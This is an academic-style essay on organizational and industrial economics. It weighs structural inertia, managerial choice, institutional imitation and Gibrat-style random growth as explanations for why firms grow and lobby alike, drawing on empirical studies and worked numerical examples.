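In 1977 Hannan and Freeman treated inertia mainly as an obstacle to adaptation, but in 1984 they argued that selection itself produces inertia. Customers, investors and courts prefer organizations that deliver consistent quality and can explain afterwards what they did. Health care providers, for example, need to show that their doctors followed accepted forms of treatment (Kelly and Amburgey, 1991). Organizations can meet these demands only if their structure stays nearly the same from day to day. But the formal goals and standard procedures that keep the structure stable also make it hard to change on purpose. Selection for reliability and accountability therefore leaves a population of organizations that resist change.

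An organization is structurally inert if it reorganizes much more slowly than the conditions around it change. A university that needs five years to open a department is inert if demand for graduates shifts every two years, but not if it shifts every thirty. Hannan and Freeman expected an organization's core features (its mission, authority structure, technology and marketing strategy) to resist change the most, and peripheral features to change more easily. They predicted that an organization that changes its core loses the reliability it has built up, so its risk of failure rises toward that of a new organization. If it survives, the risk falls again as the new structure settles.

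Twenty years later, Hannan, Pólos and Carroll (2004), in *The evolution of inertia*, derived a version of the claim as a theorem. In a closed population, which no new organizations enter, the median level of inertia rises over time. Suppose that 50 firms never reorganize and 50 others do so in one year out of five. If every firm has a 5% chance of failing in an ordinary year and a 15% chance in a year when it reorganizes, the second group fails at an average of 7% a year. After 20 years, about 18 firms remain in the first group and 12 in the second, so the share that never reorganizes has risen from 50% to 60%, although no firm has become more rigid.

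Under the theorem, selection also favors inertia more strongly when organizations are intricate and their members can't see how the parts affect one another. In such an organization, a small change can require others that nobody planned. Real industries, however, are open to new firms, which may bring flexibility back in. I also assumed in my example that reorganizing never helps a firm.

### Testing whether change kills

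In a 1993 study, Terry Amburgey, Dawn Kelly and William Barnett tested structural inertia theory on 1,011 Finnish newspapers over 193 years. A newspaper's estimated risk of failure rose immediately after it changed and then declined, as the theory predicts. A change also made further changes of the same type more likely for a while, which fits less well with the idea that organizations can hardly change. Some of the added risk may have existed before the change, because a newspaper that is losing readers has more reason to try something new.

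Barnett and Glenn Carroll reviewed the research in 1995 and found the evidence fragmentary and sometimes contradictory. They recommended separating the process of changing from the content of the change. The process effect is the disruption, such as staff learning new jobs and old customers leaving before new ones arrive. The content effect is the difference between the old arrangement and the new one. A firm that survives the disruption may end up better off or in a worse market.

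In this invented example, 100 firms stay as they are and fail at 5% a year. Another 100 reorganize, which raises their failure rate to 15% in the first year, but the new arrangement suits them better, and after that they fail at 3% a year.

| Firms left after | Did not reorganize | Reorganized |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 95 | 85 |
| 6 years | 74 | 73 |
| 7 years | 70 | 71 |
| 20 years | 36 | 48 |

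Accurate measurements of these firms would suggest that reorganizing makes them more likely to fail over five years but helps them over twenty.

In *Shifting Gears, Shifting Niches*, Dobrev, Kim and Carroll separated the effects of changing position (process) from the effects of the position itself (content), using data on 2,197 American car manufacturers between 1885 and 1981. They defined a firm's position by the range of engine power across its models and counted a change in the midpoint of that range as a shift. For example, if a firm sold cars of 20 to 40 horsepower one year and 30 to 50 the next, its midpoint moved from 30 to 40. They accounted separately for the merits of the position, including its distance from the four largest producers and the number of rivals with overlapping ranges.

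On average, a shift had no statistically significant effect on a firm's risk of failing, but the effect varied greatly with size. For a firm that made 2,600 cars a year, shifting multiplied the risk by about 1.7. The increase was smaller for firms above or below that size, and it disappeared for firms that made fewer than about six cars or more than about a million. A broad range of models also reduced the added risk. At 2,600 cars a year, a range of 67 horsepower was enough to cancel it, though the average range was only 13.

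The study partly supports the theory. Its strongest result is that change endangers medium-sized firms, even after allowing for where they ended up. But carmakers moved their midpoints in 52% of the yearly records, which is a lot for a core feature that is supposed to resist change. Either engine power is less central than Dobrev and colleagues assumed, or carmakers were not very inert. Unlike the newspapers' risk, a carmaker's risk showed no sign of declining in the years after its last shift. The historical sources don't explain why most firms stopped making cars, so the study had to count unexplained disappearances as failures. Struggling firms may have been more likely to shift, although a second estimate that tried to correct for such differences gave much the same pattern.

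Heather Haveman's 1992 study of California savings and loan associations found that change could also improve both performance and survival when associations were responding to a drastic shift in conditions and building on skills they already had. This exception is fairly narrow, because an association that moves into a related kind of lending changes direction only slightly.

A firm that keeps its position is not always inert either. In 1938 Ford began developing a car that was smaller and lighter than its regular model, to reach a new group of customers. After several years, the company found that the smaller car would cost only $36 less to build, and dropped the project. Its managers had considered changing position and had a good reason not to, but in a table of yearly positions Ford would look like a firm that could not change.

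### Managers with room to choose

John Child, a British organization researcher, made the classic case for strategic choice in 1972. He argued that a leading group of managers chooses an organization's structure, in response to scholars who explained structure by size, technology and environment. These managers also choose which markets to enter, and so choose much of the environment that is supposed to constrain them. If the firm is powerful enough, they can change that environment too. Structure is only one influence on performance, so a profitable firm can often organize itself as its managers prefer without much harm.

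Suppose a company earns 12% on its capital and its owners would be content with 8%. Its managers can use the difference to keep an old factory open, build a research laboratory or enter a foreign market. As Alchian's theory allows, it will be a long time before competition stops them.

Managers' freedom to choose explains the differences between firms better than the similarities. An explanation of growth has to show why managers so often choose to expand when they have other options. Penrose gave one answer in her 1959 book on the growth of firms. A new factory takes up most of its managers' attention at first, but once the work becomes routine they have spare time, which the firm is already paying for and can use to expand. Managers also limit how fast a firm can grow, because newcomers need time to learn to work with the existing team. Penrose thought managers would generally want to retain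 earnings to pay for expansion, and pay shareholders only enough to keep them satisfied.

In the same year, William Baumol argued that large firms try to sell as much as possible, provided that profit stays high enough for shareholders. Suppose a firm that makes lamps at a cost of $20 each can sell 40 a day at $60 or 50 a day at $50. At $60 it earns a daily profit of $1,600 on sales of $2,400, and at $50 it earns $1,500 on sales of $2,500. A firm that maximized profit would charge $60. The managers Baumol described would charge $50 if shareholders accepted a profit of $1,500, because executives' pay seemed to follow sales more closely than profit and because banks, dealers and employees lose confidence in a firm whose sales are shrinking.

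Robin Marris's 1964 version replaced the level of sales with the rate of growth as the managers' goal and added the threat of takeover. Managers who spend too much on expansion depress the share price until an outsider finds it worthwhile to buy the company and dismiss them. In this model, selection works against excessive growth by removing managers, though the firm itself may survive.

Michael Jensen thought this penalty was often too weak. In 1986 he defined free cash flow as the cash left after a firm has paid for every project that earns more than its cost of capital. Shareholders would do better to receive this money, but managers prefer to spend it, since a larger firm gives them more power and usually more pay. Jensen's main example was the oil industry after the price rises of the 1970s. Oil companies had more cash than they could profitably spend on drilling, yet they kept spending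 heavily on exploration, and some bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil acquired the owner of the Montgomery Ward department stores, and Exxon bought a maker of office equipment.

There is good evidence that executive pay rises with firm size. George Baker, Jensen and Kevin Murphy reported in 1988 that a firm 10% larger than another pays its top executive about 3% more. This doesn't prove that an executive who expands a firm will get a raise, because large firms may hire more sought-after people, but it gives ambitious managers a reason to expect one.

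Managers' desire for pay and prestige can explain why firms with different purposes grow alike. The chief executives of a publisher and a brewery may both earn more and enjoy more prestige if their companies double in size. Growth would then be planned, but it would serve the managers' goals and not necessarily those of the owners or founders.

Selection could leave most large firms run by managers who want growth, even if many other managers don't. If only half of all chief executives want to expand, they will eventually run most of the largest companies, because firms that reinvest outgrow the others. Someone who interviewed only the heads of those companies might conclude that executives in general want growth. The managers' motives are still a cause of each firm's growth.

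### Do different managers make a difference?

If managers have latitude, a firm's behavior should depend on who runs it. Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar tested this in a 2003 study of about 500 top managers who had each worked for at least two large American companies. They compared each manager's firms with one another and with other firms to estimate how much of a company's behavior went with the manager. Managers differed consistently in how much they invested, how much they borrowed and how readily they bought other companies. On average, managers with MBAs followed more aggressive strategies, and managers from older generations were more conservative.

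Boards choose their managers, so a board that wants to expand may hire an executive known for expanding, who will then appear to have changed the firm. In 2013, Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce studied chief executives who left for reasons such as death or poor health, and found no unusual changes in company policies afterwards. Policies did change after other kinds of departure, when the board had presumably wanted a change. This weakens the claim that executives impose their personal styles on firms. It does less to weaken the case for strategic choice, since a board that picks a new leader to carry out a new plan is also making a choice.

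An experiment in India provides clearer evidence that existing firms can change. In a study published in 2013, Nicholas Bloom, Benn Eifert, Aprajit Mahajan, David McKenzie and John Roberts worked with 17 textile firms near Mumbai and randomly chose 11 to receive free help from a consulting company. Over five months, the consultants studied these firms' plants and helped them introduce some of 38 standard practices, such as recording defects, servicing looms on schedule and tracking yarn. The other six firms received only a one-month diagnosis, which the researchers needed to collect comparable data.

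The plants that received full help raised the share of these practices they used by about 38 percentage points, compared with 12 points in the other group. Their productivity rose by 17% in the first year, and within three years these firms had opened more plants than the comparison firms. Because the researchers assigned the help at random, the gap is hard to explain by weaker firms closing or by owners differing in ambition. But the sample was small, and all the firms were in one trade.

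The same experiment shows that competition had done little beforehand to improve the mills' management. The practices were common in other countries, and most would have paid for themselves quickly, but many owners had not heard of them or doubted that they would help. Tariffs protected the mills from foreign cloth. Better-run firms did not take over the market either, because owners were reluctant to trust managers from outside the family. The number of male relatives available to run plants predicted a firm's size better than the quality of its management did. Growth in this industry was limited by a shortage of trusted managers, which Penrose would have recognized but none of the theories of ambitious executives mentions.

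The researchers returned about nine years after the experiment and published a follow-up in 2020. The original plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted but still used clearly more than the comparison plants did. Many practices had also spread to other plants in the same firms, but few had spread to other firms. Common explanations for dropping a practice were that a manager had left or that the directors lacked time. A change that depends on particular people can therefore last for years without becoming an established routine in the organization.

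### Where the two sides part

Part of the disagreement is about which features change. None of the 38 practices altered what the Indian mills made, who controlled them or whom they sold to, so an ecologist could accept all the results and call the changes peripheral. That defense is reasonable here, but it is too easy to make if researchers decide what counts as core only after seeing which changes proved dangerous. Dobrev and colleagues point out that one study treated replacing a chief executive as peripheral, while another treated replacing a newspaper's editor-in-chief as core. Different organizations may well have different cores, but researchers need to identify them before counting failures.

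The time scale matters too, because a management team can reorganize a division in a year, while the population of firms may take decades to turn over. Hannan and Freeman used the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American industrial corporations, to show that selection reaches even the largest companies. Of the 500 firms on the 1955 list, 268 were still there in 1975, 122 had merged into other firms, 109 had dropped off the list, and only one, a company in the Cuban sugar business, had been liquidated. If a merged company keeps its factories and staff under new owners, it is unclear whether it has been replaced or redirected.

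Hannan and Freeman expected large organizations to be more inert, while Child's argument suggests that powerful ones have more latitude. Evidence from the car industry partly supports both. The risk of shifting position rose with size up to 2,600 cars a year, then fell, and the very largest firms could shift without added risk. The four largest firms also defined the center of the market, so they made up much of the environment for other carmakers. When Ford or General Motors changed its engines, smaller carmakers had to decide whether to follow.

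In 1985 Lawrence Hrebiniak and William Joyce tried to reconcile the two positions. They argued that choice and constraint are separate scales, because managers can have a great deal of both or very little of either. The two scales give four situations, shown here with examples.

| | Managers have little choice | Managers have much choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight outside constraints** | Selection decides: a small wheat farm | Firms choose within limits: a drug company under strict regulation |
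| **Loose outside constraints** | Firms drift: a cash-rich company with no new skills | Firms adapt by design: a company with a strong patent and several possible markets |

The scheme shows that a constrained firm need not be passive. A drug company can't sell an unapproved medicine, but it can choose which diseases to work on. The scheme predicts little by itself, though, because almost any outcome fits somewhere in the table. To test it, a researcher would have to place firms in the table first, then check whether those at the top left were replaced more often and those at the bottom right redirected themselves more often.

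Daniel Levinthal (1991) goes further by linking adaptation and selection. A firm that learns to do something well becomes more reliable but also more committed to doing it that way. Successful adaptation therefore creates inertia, which keeps firms different long enough for selection to act on them. Past success also gives a firm money and goodwill that let it survive mistakes. On this view, a carmaker can redirect itself early on, become attached to what worked and then live on its reserves for years after conditions change. The car data fit part of this account. A firm that had shifted its position 17 times was about twice as likely to shift again as one that had never shifted, and more than four times as likely in years when the center of the market stood still. Dobrev and colleagues interpret this as firms repeating a familiar move when nothing required it, although the firms may also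 have seen opportunities that the measure of the market's center missed.

Levinthal's account is more useful for explaining convergence because it allows the balance between selection and choice to differ from one behavior to another. Lobbying touches none of the four core features. A steelmaker that opens an office in Washington still makes the same steel, in the same furnaces, for the same customers. The theory of inertia therefore gives no reason why existing firms could not take up lobbying in large numbers, as many American companies did in the 1970s. Large firms, which are the most likely to lobby, can also best afford to try it. Growth is a more mixed case. A steelmaker that builds a second mill is doing more of what it already does, but the ecologists' warning applies to one that moves into computers, because it has to change its technology and its customers at once.

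## The case for imitation and outside pressure: institutional isomorphism

A steelmaker can open a Washington office without disturbing its furnaces or its customers, and it may want one because every respectable steelmaker has one and a company without one looks careless. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) gave an early and influential version of this explanation in *Institutionalized Organizations*, arguing that organizations adopt many of their departments, job titles and procedures because society considers them proper, whether or not they improve the work.

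Meyer and Rowan questioned the usual theory that formal structure spread because it was the best way to coordinate complicated work. Researchers kept finding organizations in which staff broke the rules, nobody carried out the decisions and inspections were too vague to control anything. If formal structure often fails to coordinate the work, coordination can't be the only reason nearly every organization has it.

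Their alternative begins with what outsiders take for granted. Once psychologists had a theory of how to select employees, and colleges certified people to apply it, a large firm without a personnel department began to look negligent. A firm that looks negligent can lose money in court or through higher insurance premiums. A No Smoking sign helps protect a building's owner even if no one enforces it. A company may employ economists whose forecasts nobody reads or believes, because the forecasts reassure investors and give managers an excuse if a plan fails. Meyer and Rowan called such beliefs about proper structure "myths", meaning that people accept them without checking whether the structures work.

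Structures adopted for appearance can get in the way of the work. Meyer and Rowan thought that organizations often cope by decoupling, which means keeping the official structure for show while staff do the job however they can. Managers then avoid close inspection, which would expose the gap. Organizations in the same industry may therefore look alike on paper but differ a good deal in practice. Counting government-affairs offices may overstate how much organizations lobby, since some of those offices may do little lobbying.

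Meyer and Rowan expected appearance to matter more for some organizations than for others. Where customers can judge the product, efficiency often decides which organizations succeed. Schools are at the other extreme, because it is hard to show that a graduate is poorly educated. Carmakers fall in between, because society is organized around cars but buyers can still inspect each one.

### Coercion, copying and shared training

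In 1983, DiMaggio and Powell argued that the state and the professions had replaced market competition as the main force making organizations bureaucratic, and they called the result institutional isomorphism. It operates within an organizational field, which includes competitors and their suppliers, customers and regulators. (This Powell is the sociologist Walter W. Powell, not Lewis F. Powell Jr., the lawyer who wrote a 1971 memorandum urging American business to organize politically.)

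Coercive isomorphism comes from pressure by organizations that others depend on. A law may require factories to install pollution controls, a foundation may fund only charities with audited accounts, and a carmaker may insist that its suppliers use its quality-control system. In mimetic isomorphism, organizations copy others when they are unsure what to do. When Japan's government set out to modernize in the late nineteenth century, it modeled its courts on France's and its navy on Britain's. Normative isomorphism works through the professions. Managers who went to the same business schools, read the same journals and move between the same companies tend to think the same arrangements are normal, so they may organize their firms alike without consulting one another.

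In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, a lecture given forty years later, Powell (2023) summarized the theory in 75 words and added conditions. Where competition is fierce and depends on performance, organizations in the same niche become alike for the reasons Hannan and Freeman gave. Without such competition, they may still become alike if they belong to a well-structured field and also share a regulator, cannot predict what leads to success, or employ members of an organized profession.

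Lobbying appears to meet all these conditions among large firms. Companies in an industry face the same laws, it is hard to tell whether a lobbyist earned the fee, and many lobbyists come from the same congressional offices and agencies. Imitation is therefore a plausible reason so many companies opened Washington offices in the 1970s. Growth fits the theory less well, because a company can measure its sales and will notice if expansion loses money. Still, executives may have learned from their training and their peers that a healthy company grows.

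Institutional isomorphism differs from both planning and selection. A regulator's demand, a professional habit or a rival's example can lead firms to lobby even if no one has worked out whether lobbying would benefit them and no firm has gone out of business.

Outside pressure overlaps with both deliberate strategy and selection, however. A manager who sets up a safety department to satisfy the firm's insurer is pursuing a goal, even if the department does nothing for safety. Meyer and Rowan also claimed that conforming organizations survive better, in which case outside pressure also works through selection. If banks lend only to firms with audited accounts, for example, the others may close. Some evidence supports this claim. Jitendra Singh, David Tucker and Robert House reported in 1986 that voluntary agencies in Toronto were less likely to close once they had gained outside recognition,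 such as a charitable registration or a listing in a community directory. Better-run agencies may have found it easier to gain recognition, though.

In *Better Together*, Lander and Heugens (2017) recommend combining the two traditions because the ecologists' simple models better explain why organizations are founded and why they fail.

### Early adopters and late adopters

Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker's 1983 study of American cities is the classic test. Between 1880 and 1935, many cities introduced civil service rules that required applicants for municipal jobs to pass examinations instead of relying on political connections. Cities almost never close, so selection could not have done much to spread the reform.

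Some states required their cities to adopt the rules, and the reform spread quickly there, as one would expect from coercion. In other states it spread gradually. Before about 1915, a city's characteristics, such as its size and its share of immigrants, helped predict whether it would adopt the reform, which suggests that the early adopters were dealing with local problems. After that, these characteristics no longer predicted adoption. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that the reform had become something a properly run city was expected to have, whatever its circumstances.

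The argument is weakest for the late adopters. Tolbert and Zucker inferred these cities' motive from the absence of a correlation, but a correlation can disappear for other reasons. The cities with the greatest need had already adopted, so those that remained probably differed less from one another. Reform may also have become easier as trained examiners and model rules became available, so that it was worthwhile even for cities with milder problems.

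Studying what organizations do with a practice after they adopt it can bring researchers closer to direct evidence of conformity. In 1997 James Westphal, Ranjay Gulati and Stephen Shortell studied total quality management, a program for finding and fixing errors, in more than 2,700 American hospitals. Early adopters tended to tailor the program to their own needs, while later ones tended to take the standard version. But Mark Kennedy and Peer Fiss, who also studied hospitals, reported in 2009 that wanting to perform better and wanting to look good went together, which makes it hard to assign one motive to early adopters and the other to late ones.

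The standard example among business firms is the multidivisional form, in which a headquarters supervises semi-independent divisions, each responsible for its own profit. Du Pont and General Motors adopted it in the 1920s, and by some estimates 80% to 85% of the 500 largest American industrial companies eventually combined it with a diversified set of products. Fligstein (2000), in *The spread of the multidivisional form among large firms, 1919–1979*, a reprint of a 1985 article, compared several explanations for this spread and found evidence that firms were more likely to adopt the form if they had diversified, if their president had a background in sales or finance, and if other firms in their industry were changing their structures.

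Diversification supports the business historian Alfred Chandler, who saw the multidivisional form as a deliberate answer to the problems of running many product lines. The president's background is harder to classify, because finance executives may favor the form out of professional training or because it gives them more power. Imitation predicts the influence of other firms. Palmer and colleagues (1993), in *Late Adoption of the Multidivisional Form by Large United-States Corporations*, studied adoption in the 1960s and concluded that coercive and normative pressures contributed substantially.

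The form could still be useful. Among petroleum companies between 1955 and 1977, those that used it earned higher profits while it was still spreading, so a company that copied it then would have been copying something that worked.

In a meta-analysis, *Structure! agency! (and other quarrels)*, Heugens and Lander (2009) found that social pressure had only a weak influence on what organizations do, and that its strength varied between fields. Organizations that adopted the standard templates did better both symbolically, in how others regarded them, and substantively, in results such as profit. The substantive gain is less secure, since a draft two years earlier had reported only symbolic gains. If it holds, it counts against the idea that conformity is mostly ceremony, although successful firms may simply find it easier to conform.

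### Copying, or reacting to the same thing?

Fligstein's result about other firms in the industry could mean that the firms copied one another. It could also mean that their markets changed in ways that made the new structure useful to all of them at about the same time. Similar behavior within a group doesn't by itself show whether its members influence one another, a difficulty the economist Charles Manski called the reflection problem in 1993.

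The shape of the adoption curve doesn't show whether firms copied one another either. *The Diffusion of an Administrative Innovation* fitted the multidivisional form's spread with a model that economists commonly use for new technologies. Such models typically produce an S-shaped curve, because adoption is slow while there are few users to copy, speeds up, and slows again when few firms are left to adopt. But the curve could also be S-shaped without any copying if the form were profitable only for firms with more than $100 million in sales, and an industry's firms, most of them middling in size, all grew at the same rate. A few large firms would pass that threshold early, most would pass it within a few years of one another, and the small ones would pass it late.

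Even where copying occurs, it can be a sensible way to learn, as Alchian recognized. Suppose that lobbying is as likely to pay as not, and that each manager has a private hunch that is right two times in three. The first manager follows this hunch. The second does too, but tosses a coin if the hunch conflicts with the first firm's decision. If both hire lobbyists, the third manager should hire one even against a contrary hunch, because the two earlier decisions together are stronger evidence. The same is true for every later manager. If lobbying does not pay, there is still a 22% chance that the first two firms hire lobbyists and the rest of the industry follows. Economists call this an informational cascade, and it can lead an industry to waste money even though each manager who followed had a good reason to.

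The explanations do make different predictions if researchers can find the right circumstances.

| Circumstance | Firms react to the same conditions | Firms copy in order to learn | Firms conform for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something changes for a rival only, and the rival adopts the practice | No response | Some follow | Some follow |
| Clear evidence shows that the practice does not pay | Firms drop it | Firms drop it | Firms keep it while outsiders expect it |
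| Outsiders cannot see whether a firm uses it | Spreads as before | Spreads if managers talk to one another | Spreads little |

The first row has produced the most convincing studies. Mark Leary and Michael Roberts (2014) asked whether companies copy one another's borrowing. They used movements in a rival's share price that market-wide and industry-wide movements could not explain, which they took to reflect news about that rival alone. Companies did respond to their rivals' financial decisions. Smaller and less successful firms followed the leaders, but the leaders did not follow them.

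Pouyan Foroughi, Alan Marcus, Vinh Nguyen and Hassan Tehranian (2022) studied what happened after some American states passed universal demand laws, which make it harder for shareholders to sue directors on a company's behalf. Companies under these laws added provisions that protect managers, for example against takeovers. So did companies that the laws did not cover, if they shared directors with companies that were covered. The second group's legal position had not changed, so a shared change in the law can't explain this. The study does not show whether the shared directors brought useful information or a sense of what boards normally do.

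Jing Cai and Adam Szeidl (2018) randomly assigned some of 2,820 young Chinese firms to small groups whose managers met every month for a year. The meetings raised the firms' revenue by about 8%. The researchers also gave some managers information about business opportunities, and these managers passed it on to others in their group, particularly when they were not competitors. This suggests that firms can gain from learning what others do, so a practice can be useful even if firms adopt it by imitation.

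### Objections and replies

Several critics find the mechanisms too vague. Suppose a bank tells a borrower to hire a qualified accountant, who then sets up the same reports as every other accountant. The bank's pressure is coercive, but the design of the reports comes from a profession, and the borrower may have been planning to copy a rival's reports anyway. Mark Mizruchi and Lisa Fein found in 1999 that researchers had concentrated on the mimetic mechanism and often neglected coercive explanations that fit the same evidence. Powell concedes part of this in a list headed "Friendly Fire", where he notes that coercive isomorphism resembles resource dependence, the older idea that organizations give way to those who control what they need. The best reply is to study pressures with an identifiable source. Tolbert and Zucker could separate coercion from the other mechanisms because some states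 required the reform and others did not.

Another criticism is that the theory explains why organizations become alike but neglects why they diverge. Beckert (2010) argues that the same mechanisms can produce both results. Copying makes firms alike only if they copy the same model, so a carmaker that imitates Toyota and one that imitates Ferrari will become less alike. Organizations can also resist outside pressure, and Christine Oliver described responses in 1991 ranging from compliance and compromise to open defiance and attempts to change the rules. Meyer and Rowan had already observed that carmakers try to influence the legal standards for cars, so a company may lobby against the pressures that would otherwise make it conform. Boxenbaum and Jonsson describe a wider shift in the field toward recognizing such differences.

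Powell's conditions partly answer this criticism by limiting where the theory should apply, but only if researchers check in advance whether a field meets them. A researcher who waits to see the result can attribute similarity to isomorphism and difference to conflicting pressures, and so explain any outcome.

The most damaging objection is that researchers usually study practices that spread, such as civil service rules or the multidivisional form. Jerker Denrell and Balázs Kovács showed in 2015, using simulations and the archive of the *New York Times*, that studying only things that became popular gives a biased picture of why they did. If 100 management techniques appear and five catch on, a researcher who studies those five may conclude that each firm's adoption leads others to follow, even though the same pressure failed to spread the other 95.

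Powell likewise asks which practices never become standard. The Indian textile experiment helps answer this question because the researchers chose the practices before anyone knew whether they would spread, and few of them reached rival firms.

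## The case for chance: Gibrat's law and random growth

Industrial countries have a few very large firms and many small ones. In 1931 the French engineer Robert Gibrat explained this pattern by chance alone, though planning, selection and imitation could all help produce it. Santarelli, Klomp and Thurik, in *Gibrat's Law*, call his explanation the first attempt to treat the lopsided distribution of firm sizes as the result of a random process.

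Under Gibrat's law, a firm's expected proportional growth does not depend on its size. A company with 10,000 workers is as likely to grow by 10% next year as a company with ten. In symbols:

log S(t+1) = log S(t) + ε(t)

S(t) is the firm's size in year t, and ε(t) is a random shock that has the same distribution for every firm, large or small. Growth multiplies a firm's size, and logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so over T years the shocks simply add up:

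log S(T) = log S(0) + ε(0) + ε(1) + … + ε(T−1)

*Scaling behavior in economics* explains that Gibrat also assumed a firm's growth in one year is unrelated to its growth in other years and that firms do not affect one another. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent shocks approximately follows a normal distribution. Log size is then approximately normal, so size is approximately lognormal, with many fairly small firms and a long tail of larger ones. If one year's shock has a standard deviation of σ, the standard deviation of log size after T years is σ√T, so firms that start at the same size become more unequal over time.

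Suppose that all firms start at the same size and that the yearly shock averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A firm's size then changes by between −18% and +22% in about two years out of three. After 50 years, the standard deviation of log size is 0.2 × √50, or about 1.41. The top 1% of a normal distribution begins 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so a firm in the top 1% is at least e^(2.33 × 1.41), or about 27, times the median size. The top 1% of firms hold a share of output equal to Φ(1.41 − 2.33), or about 18%, where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below x.

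| Years since the equal start | Size at the top 1% threshold, as a multiple of the median | Share of output held by the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 5% |
| 25 | 10 | 9% |
| 50 | 27 | 18% |
| 100 | 105 | 37% |

No firm in this example is better run or more ambitious than another. After 50 years, the median firm is the same size as at the start, and half of all firms have shrunk. But the average firm is 2.7 times its original size, because a firm can grow many times over but can't lose more than its whole size. A researcher who visited only the top 1% would find every company had grown at least 27-fold, and might attribute that growth to skill when it came from luck.

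### How a floor or new firms change the shape

Under Gibrat's law alone, firm sizes become more unequal forever, but the distribution of real firm sizes is much more stable. *U.S. Firm Sizes are Zipf Distributed* (Axtell, 2001) describes this stability, along with that of city sizes, as perhaps the most robust statistical regularity in the social sciences. Economists have therefore added a minimum firm size or a supply of new firms to the model.

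For example, suppose that no firm can have fewer than ten workers. Every decade, each firm has a one-third chance of doubling and a two-thirds chance of halving, except that a firm at the minimum stays there instead of halving. Above the minimum, expected growth is zero, since 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1. For the distribution to be stable, as many firms must move up from each size as come down to it. If 1,000 firms have ten workers, 333 of them will double. The 333 that replace them must come from firms with 20 workers, so there must be 500 of those. By the same reasoning, there must be 250 firms with 40 workers, 125 with 80 and so on.

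This is a power law, in which the share of firms larger than s is proportional to s^−α. Very large firms are more common when α is lower. In the example α is 1, which is known as Zipf's law, and firms ten times as large are a tenth as common. Xavier Gabaix used a floor of this kind in 1999 to explain the sizes of cities.

In 1958, Herbert Simon and Charles Bonini derived a power law for firm sizes from the entry of new firms. *The Growth of Business Firms* describes Simon's framework, in which business opportunities of equal size arrive one after another. New firms take a fixed share of them, and each of the rest goes to an existing firm with a probability proportional to its size, as in Gibrat's law. The exponent α is 1/(1 − the share that new firms take), so it is about 1.11 if new firms take a tenth. In Erzo Luttmer's 2007 model, firms close when their productivity falls too low, and new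 firms imitate the ones that remain. Selection and imitation therefore help produce the power law, although the shocks to each firm are random.

### The sizes of American firms

Robert Axtell's *Zipf distribution of US firm sizes* (2001) used 1997 data on all tax-paying US firms and found that their sizes follow Zipf's law. A draft of the paper listed 4,909 firms with 1,094 to 3,280 employees. The next three classes, each covering sizes three times as large as the class before, contained 1,657, 610 and 178 firms. The law fits the smallest firms less well. If it held exactly at every size, half of the firms with employees would have only one, but in the draft's figures 21% do.

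Kondo, Lewis and Stella (2018), in *On the U.S. Firm and Establishment Size Distributions*, repeated Axtell's calculation on confidential census records and got an α of 1.057, almost the same as his 1.059. They objected to the method because it fits a straight line to 13 grouped counts and so gives a lot of weight to the few largest firms. When they instead looked for the α that made the individual records most probable, they got about 0.6. The estimate also depended on the minimum firm size they included. It was 0.97 with a cutoff of five employees, 1.11 with 25, 1.01 with 500 and 1.23 with 10,000. If sizes followed a true power law, the estimate would be about the same at every cutoff.

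A lognormal distribution fitted better overall but greatly underestimated employment at the largest firms. In 1997, firms with at least 10,000 employees had about 25% of the jobs in the data. The fitted lognormal predicted 0.2%, and Axtell's power law predicted 37%. A combined distribution, which treats a firm's size as the product of a lognormal number and a power-law number, came closer at 16%. Kondo and colleagues again preferred the combination in *Heavy tailed but not Zipf* (2023). Gibrat's law without a minimum firm size or new firms therefore describes ordinary companies fairly well but fails to explain the largest ones, which are also the most likely to lobby.

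*Zipf's law in the distribution of Brazilian firm size* (2024) reports that a lognormal distribution sometimes fits Brazilian firm sizes better than Zipf's law does. A paper described in Marginal Revolution's *Economic growth and the rise of large firms* (2026) reports that very large firms become more common as countries grow richer, and reproduces this trend with a model in which Gibrat's law holds at every date.

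Small random steps also take a long time to produce a giant. In the 50-year example, a firm has about a one in two million chance of becoming 1,000 times larger. If giants grew by small steps, the oldest firms should dominate the top of the distribution. Arata, Yoshikawa and Okamoto (2025), in *Explaining Zipf's Law by Rapid Growth*, tested this on data on millions of Japanese firms and found that Zipf's law already holds among relatively young firms, while the sizes of older firms are closer to lognormal. Firms that grew exceptionally over several years usually did so because of one year's growth, and in the other years they grew much like other firms. Mergers can cause such jumps, but in related work Arata and colleagues found that jumps still mattered when they excluded mergers.

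This is still random growth, but only in the sense that a firm's past growth does little to predict a jump. A jump in sales may come from a product that managers had been planning for years.

### Testing the law

The result of a test of Gibrat's law depends on how the test treats firms that close. Suppose that 20 of 100 small firms close and the other 80 grow by 25%, while 5 of 100 large firms close and the other 95 grow by about 5%. If a closure counts as growth of −100%, both groups have the same average growth, zero, as they should under the law. Among survivors alone, the small firms grow about five times as fast.

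Edwin Mansfield tested Gibrat's law in three ways in 1962, using ten sets of data on American steel, oil refining and tire companies between 1916 and 1957. When he included firms that closed, the law failed in seven cases. Among surviving firms, it failed in four cases by one method and three by another. Among firms large enough to produce at an efficient scale, average growth was consistent with the law in all ten cases, but in six the growth of the largest firms varied less than that of the smallest.

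Santarelli and colleagues reviewed about 60 papers, which include Mansfield's and the following:

| Study | Firms | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Hart and Prais, 1956 | British companies listed on the stock exchange, 1885–1950 | Small, medium and large firms grew similarly |
| Simon and Bonini, 1958 | The 500 largest American industrial companies, 1954–56 | Small, medium and large firms grew similarly |
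| Evans, 1987 | 42,339 American manufacturers, 1976–80 | Growth fell with size in 89% of industries |
| Hall, 1987 | 1,778 publicly traded American manufacturers, 1972–83 | Growth fell with size |
| Fariñas and Moreno, 2000 | 1,971 Spanish manufacturers, 1990–95, counting closures | No significant difference by size |
| Geroski and colleagues, 2003 | 147 large British firms, 1955–85 | Growth was random, with no tendency toward a common size |

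Evans also found that, among firms of similar size, older ones grew more slowly. In Italy, Francesca Lotti, Enrico Santarelli and Marco Vivarelli followed new manufacturing firms from 1987 and found that the smaller ones grew faster in the first year. As the firms matured after that, Gibrat's law held or came closer to holding. New firms often start too small to be efficient and have to grow quickly to survive, which random growth alone does not explain.

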